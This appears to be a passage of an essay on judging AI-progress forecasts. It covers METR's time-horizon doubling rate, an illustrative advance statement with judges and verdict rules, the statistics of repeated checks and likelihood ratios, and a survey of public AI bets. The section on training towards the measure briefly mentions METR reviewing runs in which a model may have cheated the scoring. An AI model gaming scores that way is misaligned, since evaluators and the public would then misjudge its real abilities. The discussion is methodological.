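| Kurzweil, 2001 and 2005 | Partly: calculations per second per $1,000, of no set type | Yes: doubling every year or faster | In effect none allowed, with a successor due by 2019 | Rate failed; succession void |
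| Airspeed, extended from 1965 (hypothetical) | Yes, if the record's rules apply | Yes: doubling every 11 years | No | Failed by 1976 |
| *AI and Compute*, 2018, read as a forecast | Yes: computing power of the largest training runs | Yes: doubling every 3.4 months | No | Failed by 2020 |
| METR, March 2025 | Yes, but with no rule for new tasks | Yes: doubling every seven months | No | Passing as a minimum rate; borderline as a constant one |
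| Greenblatt's fast scenario | Yes | Eight hours by August 2025, recalled afterwards | No | Failed; reached about six months late |
| Greenblatt, August 2025 | Partly: an imagined extension of METR's tasks | Yes: doubling every 170 days for two years | No | Too slow so far |
| Cotra, January 2026 | Yes | Yes: median of 24 hours by 31 December | No | Median too low |
| Cotra, March 2026 | Only if METR could make longer tasks | Yes: over 100 hours by 31 December | No | Not reached by 20 November |
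| Ge and colleagues, single curve | Yes | Yes: inflection in June 2025 | No | Failed before publication |
| Ge and colleagues, two-part model | Yes, but METR has since changed the tasks | Yes: levelling off after July 2026 | No, and "breakthrough" left undefined | Probably failed |
| *World Energy Outlook* on solar | Yes: capacity installed each year | Yes: little or no growth | No | Failed repeatedly |

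## A complete test, from wording to verdict

Of the forecasts in the last section, only Kurzweil's limited how long a successor paradigm could take to arrive. The advance statement below also sets a limit, along with the other terms a judge would need to reach a verdict. It is an illustration that nobody has committed to, and a real defender might choose different numbers.

### An advance statement, dated 5 December 2026 (illustration)

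| Term | Wording |
| --- | --- |
| Main claim (sustained rate) | From 31 December 2026 to 31 December 2028, the record time horizon will double every 3.6 months on average, whatever the cause. |
| Second claim (restored rate) | If growth flattens in that period, a successor will restore the required rate within nine months. |
| Measure | METR's 50% time horizon for the best public model from any company, on the tasks METR introduced in November 2026. The starting value is 40 hours. A model's attempt at a task may cost no more than a skilled person's wages for the same task. |
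| Late or missing scores | A model counts if it came out by the check date and METR publishes its score within two months. A half-year in which METR tests no leading model does not count as flat. |
| Public tasks | If leaving out the public tasks lowers the leading model's horizon by more than 30%, only the private tasks count. |
| New versions | METR must score at least eight models on both versions and publish a conversion, which also applies to the required rate. |
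| Backup measure | If the leading model's 95% interval spans more than a factor of eight, or fewer than ten tasks are as long as its horizon, the ECI decides both claims from the first day, at 14 points a year. |
| Band | 4.4 to 9.0 doublings over the two years, or 15 to 41 ECI points. |
| Flattening | Growth of less than 0.83 doublings (78%) between one half-yearly check and the next, or less than 3.5 ECI points. |
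| Successor | A training method or model design that no record-setting model used before the flattening. |
| Gap | It starts with the release of the last model that put the horizon at least 0.83 doublings above its level six months earlier. It ends at the start of the first six months that bring another 0.83 doublings, leaving out the jump from the successor's first model. |
| Spending | If the horizon doubles fewer than 1.4 times per doubling of training compute (against an assumed 1.8 today), a pass does not count as support for new paradigms. |
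| Checks | 30 June and 31 December in 2027 and 2028. Only the last decides the main claim. A gap still open then runs until it has a verdict. |
| Judges | Three people who work for no AI company. Each side picks one, and those two pick the third. |
| Concessions | Each side publishes the verdict under its own name within a month and says how far it has changed its mind. |

The band uses the earlier illustrative noise of 0.7 doublings a year, and the ECI figures assume 4 points. If the claim were true and gaps averaged three months, a wait would exceed nine months about 5% of the time.

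Several of the terms follow *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, a question on the play-money prediction market Manifold. It uses a line fitted through the models that set a record in the preceding 12 months. It also has a similar cost limit, a rule for new task sets and a named judge, Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the AI 2027 forecast.

A less careful question shows why the starting value matters. Manifold's *Will the METR long-horizons have a >6 month doubling time* asked whether growth would stay that slow for at least four months before 2026. One trader thought this had already happened, because the doubling time between o3 and GPT-5 was about 6.5 months. Another replied that o3 had been above the trend line, so starting there made later growth look slow. Traders also had to ask whether the question meant the 50% or the 80% horizon. A real statement should take its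 starting value from METR's fitted trend on the first day, not from the latest record.

The two-month allowance for late scores comes from the Manifold market *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?*, whose top two ranges were 16 to 24 hours and 24 hours or more. METR's May estimate for Mythos Preview, "at least 16 hours", fits both.

The test would probably need the backup measure. At the required rate, the record horizon would reach about 400 hours by the end of 2027 and 4,000 hours, or two years of full-time work, by the end of 2028. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, March 2026) noted that none of METR's tasks was longer than 30 hours. The November set includes longer tasks, but hardly ones that take two years. In a small informal poll, METR staff gave around a 40% chance that the result at the end of 2026 would be too ambiguous to judge.

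### The verdict for each outcome

| Outcome | Verdict | Who concedes what |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No flattening, growth within the band | Main claim holds; succession untested | The sceptic concedes that no plateau came by the end of 2028. The defender gets no credit for predicting a successor. |
| Flattening, then a successor in time | Second claim holds; the band decides the main claim | The sceptic concedes that a successor arrived on time once. |
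| Flattening, then a late successor or none | Second claim fails; the band decides the main claim | The defender concedes the second claim, even if a successor arrives later. |
| Growth below the band, but never flat | Main claim fails; succession untested | The defender concedes the rate. |
| Rate kept up by extra spending | Main claim holds, without support for new paradigms | The defender concedes that better methods were not the main cause. |
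| Growth above the band | Constant rate fails | The defender concedes that the trend was not steady. The sceptic concedes that there was no plateau. |
| Time horizon exhausted | The ECI decides; void if it is unusable too | Nobody concedes, but the void test stays on record. |

If growth flattens and the old method then recovers by itself, the second claim is void, because no successor took over.

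The fourth outcome is easy to overlook. If the horizon doubled every six months, it would never count as flat, but it would double only four times in two years, short of the floor of 4.4 doublings. A defender who had promised only that a successor would follow any flattening could call that a success.

The sixth outcome may be the most likely way for the main claim to fail. If AI automates most AI research in 2027, as Lifland and colleagues forecast, growth will presumably rise above the band.

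### Three invented series

Suppose that METR's tasks stay usable and the record horizon, in hours, develops in one of these ways:

| | Steady growth | Short stall | Long stall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 31 December 2026 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 30 June 2027 | 110 | 120 | 160 |
| 31 December 2027 | 330 | 120 | 160 |
| 30 June 2028 | 900 | 600 | 190 |
| 31 December 2028 | 3,000 | 2,000 | 600 |
| Total doublings | 6.2 | 5.6 | 3.9 |
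| Main claim | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| Second claim | Untested | Holds | Fails |

With steady growth, the smallest half-yearly gain is 1.4 doublings, well above the threshold for flattening. The total is slightly below the 6.7 doublings the required rate implies, but comfortably within the band.

In the short stall, the last model to keep up comes out on 15 June 2027, and nothing beats it that year. The judges therefore record a flattening in December, and the defender has until 15 March 2028. On 1 February, a company releases the first model built with a new method, and its horizon is 300 hours. The judges ignore that jump and look at the next six months, when the horizon rises from 300 to 900 hours, or 1.6 doublings. The gap between the June and February models is seven and a half months, so the second claim holds.

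In the long stall, progress is faster at first. The last model to keep up comes out on 1 June 2027 with a horizon of 160 hours, which sets a deadline of 1 March 2028 for a recovery to begin. Any recovery that began by then would show by 1 September, but the record is still 190 hours on that date, so the second claim fails. A new method arrives in October and lifts the horizon to 600 hours by the end of the year. This comes too late to change the result for the second claim, and 600 hours is not enough to meet the main claim.

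If the new method had lifted the horizon to 900 hours, the total would have been 4.5 doublings. The main claim would have held, because fast growth in early 2027 would have made up for most of a year and a half of near-stagnation. The second claim would still have failed because of that stall, which someone who read only the main verdict would have missed.

After the short stall, recovery needs only 0.83 doublings in six months, half the required rate, because growth over so short a period is noisy. This low threshold is a weakness, because a successor that really grew at half the required rate would pass about half the time. A stricter threshold would fail more of these successors, but also more of those that had truly restored the old rate.

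### Repeated checks

Someone who tests each quarter's growth separately for two years makes eight checks. If each has a 5% chance of a false alarm and they are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.95⁸ = 0.34

or about one in three. Checking total growth since the start is less risky, because the totals overlap and tend to be high or low together. Even so, the chance of at least one false alarm in eight checks is about one in six.

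The simplest remedy is to base the verdict on one check, as in the statement above. The earlier checks can only determine when we start timing a gap, so a false alarm in one of them does little harm.

People who need an earlier answer can divide the 5% among the checks. With eight checks, each gets about 0.6%. This makes the floor much lower. After one year, the main claim would fail only if the horizon had doubled fewer than about 0.5 times, instead of 1.8. A real slowdown would then be hard to detect before the end.

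The same arithmetic applies to a sceptic who watches eight measures and announces a plateau when one stalls. The illustrated statement also has an overall risk of error above 5%, because each end of the band has a 5% risk and the gap limit has another 5% if growth flattens.

### How much one failure should count

A defender may fairly object that one failed prediction should lower confidence in a view that rests on decades of history, but hardly justifies abandoning it. How much to doubt the general claim depends on how much better the rival view predicted the result.

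The likelihood ratio measures this. It is the probability of the result under one view divided by its probability under the other. If waits are memoryless, a plateau of at least a year has a probability of about 2% (e^(−12/3)) when waits average three months and about 82% (e^(−12/60)) when they average five years.

The ratio is about 45 to 1 in favour of long gaps, which multiplies the odds a person gave to long gaps beforehand by 45. At the nine-month deadline the ratio is only about 17 to 1, so another three months without recovery adds a good deal of evidence.

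A quick recovery is evidence for the claim. A gap of exactly four months is about 5.6 times as likely if gaps average three months as it is if they average five years.

| Confidence in short gaps beforehand | After a four-month gap | After a one-year plateau | After two separate one-year plateaus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 58% | 0.6% | 0.01% |
| 80% | 96% | 8% | 0.2% |
| 99% | 99.8% | 69% | 5% |

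So a defender who began 99% confident in short gaps could reasonably still believe in them after one long plateau, but not after two. A defender who began at 80% should give up that belief after the first. If both sides publish their starting figures, neither can later pretend to have been more or less certain than they were.

The ratio of 45 depends on which two views are compared. With the earlier heavy-tailed distribution, which gives a year-long plateau a 15% chance, the ratio falls to about 5.5, and someone who was 80% confident in the claim drops only to 42%. But a heavy tail also makes a short gap weaker evidence for the claim.

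Likelihood ratios also apply to the main claim. With the same noise, a two-year test has about an 83% chance of detecting a return to the old seven-month doubling time and a 5% chance of a false alarm. A failure is therefore about 17 times as likely under the slowdown as under the faster trend. The ratio in favour of the faster trend after a pass is only about 5.6, because the test would miss a real slowdown 17% of the time.

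### Training towards the measure

Once money or reputation depends on a measure, AI developers have a reason to raise it directly, and METR's horizon is already famous enough to give them that reason. The most obvious way is to train on the test tasks, so METR keeps about 85% of them private. It also requires outside companies running models on these tasks to retain no data. Its staff review runs in which a model may have cheated the scoring.

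The 30% rule in the statement is a further check that doesn't require anyone to decide whether the developer had cheated. It might sometimes penalise a model whose developer had not cheated, as it would have done with Claude Opus 4.6.

Keeping tasks private doesn't prevent a developer from training on thousands of similar ones. This is harder to call cheating, because a model that gets better at long programming tasks in general has really improved. But the measure then becomes a weaker guide to performance on other work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two that lead the ECI, met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee. This shows a gap between benchmark scores and performance on real work, which could have many causes. If the gap grew over time, that would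 be evidence of training towards the measure.

Judges could use a sealed set of tasks to check whether the measured gain carries over to other tasks. An outside group would write the tasks before the test begins, keep them hidden from all developers, and run the first and last record-holders on them. If METR's horizon had doubled six times but results on the sealed tasks implied only three doublings, the main claim would still hold for the named measure. The judges would also report that at least part of the gain did not carry over.

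Forecasters can easily overestimate how much developers influence benchmark scores. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes forecasters who expected fast gains on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, partly because laboratories train specifically for it. The median forecast was 88%, but the best score was about 81%. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, many expected companies to avoid publicising high scores that might bring scrutiny. The median forecast was 62%, but the result was 82%.

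### Bets and registered forecasts

Those figures come from a survey of 421 people, who registered their forecasts for 2025 in advance. The main results were:

| Question | Median forecast | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
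| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The survey's own question about whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for AI persuasion became void when OpenAI dropped the category in April. The OSWorld result rose from 66.3% to 72.6% after Epoch AI published its analysis, which is another argument for a fixed rule on late scores. The AI 2027 team took part in the survey and reported its own errors. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that two members of the team did worst on RE-Bench, where they had expected faster progress.

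Bets with money are rarer, and their terms are often poor. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* (2022), Barnett and Besiroglu offered to bet up to $1,000 that no more than one of seven milestones would occur by 2026, at even odds, or by 2030, at three to one. The milestones included a score above 90% on MATH (a set of competition problems), a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad and a robot that could reliably handle dishes. The terms excluded models trained on the test questions.

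Two people accepted the bet. Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu that December, both well before the deadline, and both paid. Barnett admitted that the predictions had been poor and that anyone who knew the benchmarks could have seen it. For example, he had thought random guessing would score 20% on one of them, when it would actually score 25%. He had not looked through the MATH problems until an AI did unexpectedly well on them.

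The odds were also a poor match for the disagreement. Anyone who took the 2030 version risked $3,000 to win $1,000, so they needed to be over 75% sure of winning. But the post that provoked the bet had claimed only that AI was more than 30% likely to be dangerous soon, so a person could believe the post and still sensibly refuse the bet.

A bettor can also say in advance what losing would mean. In a discussion of *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, someone asked the bettor how he would change his mind if AI did not come close to winning gold. He replied that he would think superintelligence was further away and that the bottleneck was probably search algorithms rather than computing power. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached a gold-medal score in July 2025, so he did not have to change his mind.

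The best-known open bet is between Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of current AI, and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists their ten tasks, such as following the plot of a new film and writing a Pulitzer-quality book. If AI can do at least eight, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. At those stakes, Brundage needed to be about 91% confident to break even. At one point, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance. A panel will decide the outcome with broad discretion, which may be unavoidable for criteria such as whether a screenplay deserves an Oscar.

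Numerical terms can also measure the wrong thing. *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* stakes $5,000 against $25,000 on a crash by the end of 2026. It defines a crash as at least two of three events: annual revenue below $1.6 billion at OpenAI, annual revenue below $400 million at Anthropic, or a quarter below $8.5 billion for Nvidia's data centre business. AI revenue is now many times higher, so the side predicting a crash has almost certainly lost. But revenue could have stopped growing without meeting any of these terms, so the result doesn't show whether it plateaued.

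Some forecasters have good reasons not to bet. Long bets tie up money for years, and *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes one that runs to the end of 2044. People who expect AI to transform or destroy the economy may also have little use for their winnings. The economist Bryan Caplan solved this problem in a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects AI to cause human extinction, by paying him at the start. Yudkowsky must repay him with a profit if the world is still here in 2030. An advance statement needs no stake, so neither reason justifies failing to make one.

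Other offers to bet are not accepted, including two made to Elon Musk over his AI forecasts. In *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) challenged his forecasts of AGI. When Musk later predicted AI smarter than any one human by about the end of 2025, Marcus offered another bet, which an investor raised to $10 million, as Marcus recounts in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*.

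The writer Freddie deBoer has also offered Alexander a bet that the US economy will still be "normal" on 14 February 2029. Kling quotes him in *AI and the Economy* as choosing economic statistics because vague terms like AGI let people move the goalposts. DeBoer wins only if every condition on a long list is met. For instance, unemployment must be no higher than 18%, and no occupational category may lose half its jobs. As with repeated checks, each extra condition gives him another chance to lose. In *zeshen's Shortform*, zeshen would take deBoer's side on every condition except the one on occupations, because some of the categories are very small. Traders on Manifold's *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?* have given him a 61% chance.

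Alexander declined the 2029 date but offered to make the same bet for 2036, according to *People are now making wagers on when the Singularity will kick off*. He expects AGI in the early 2030s and thinks economic effects that large might take a few more years. The bet wouldn't test the stacked S-curve claim at either date, because METR's time horizon could keep doubling on schedule for years without unemployment reaching 18%.
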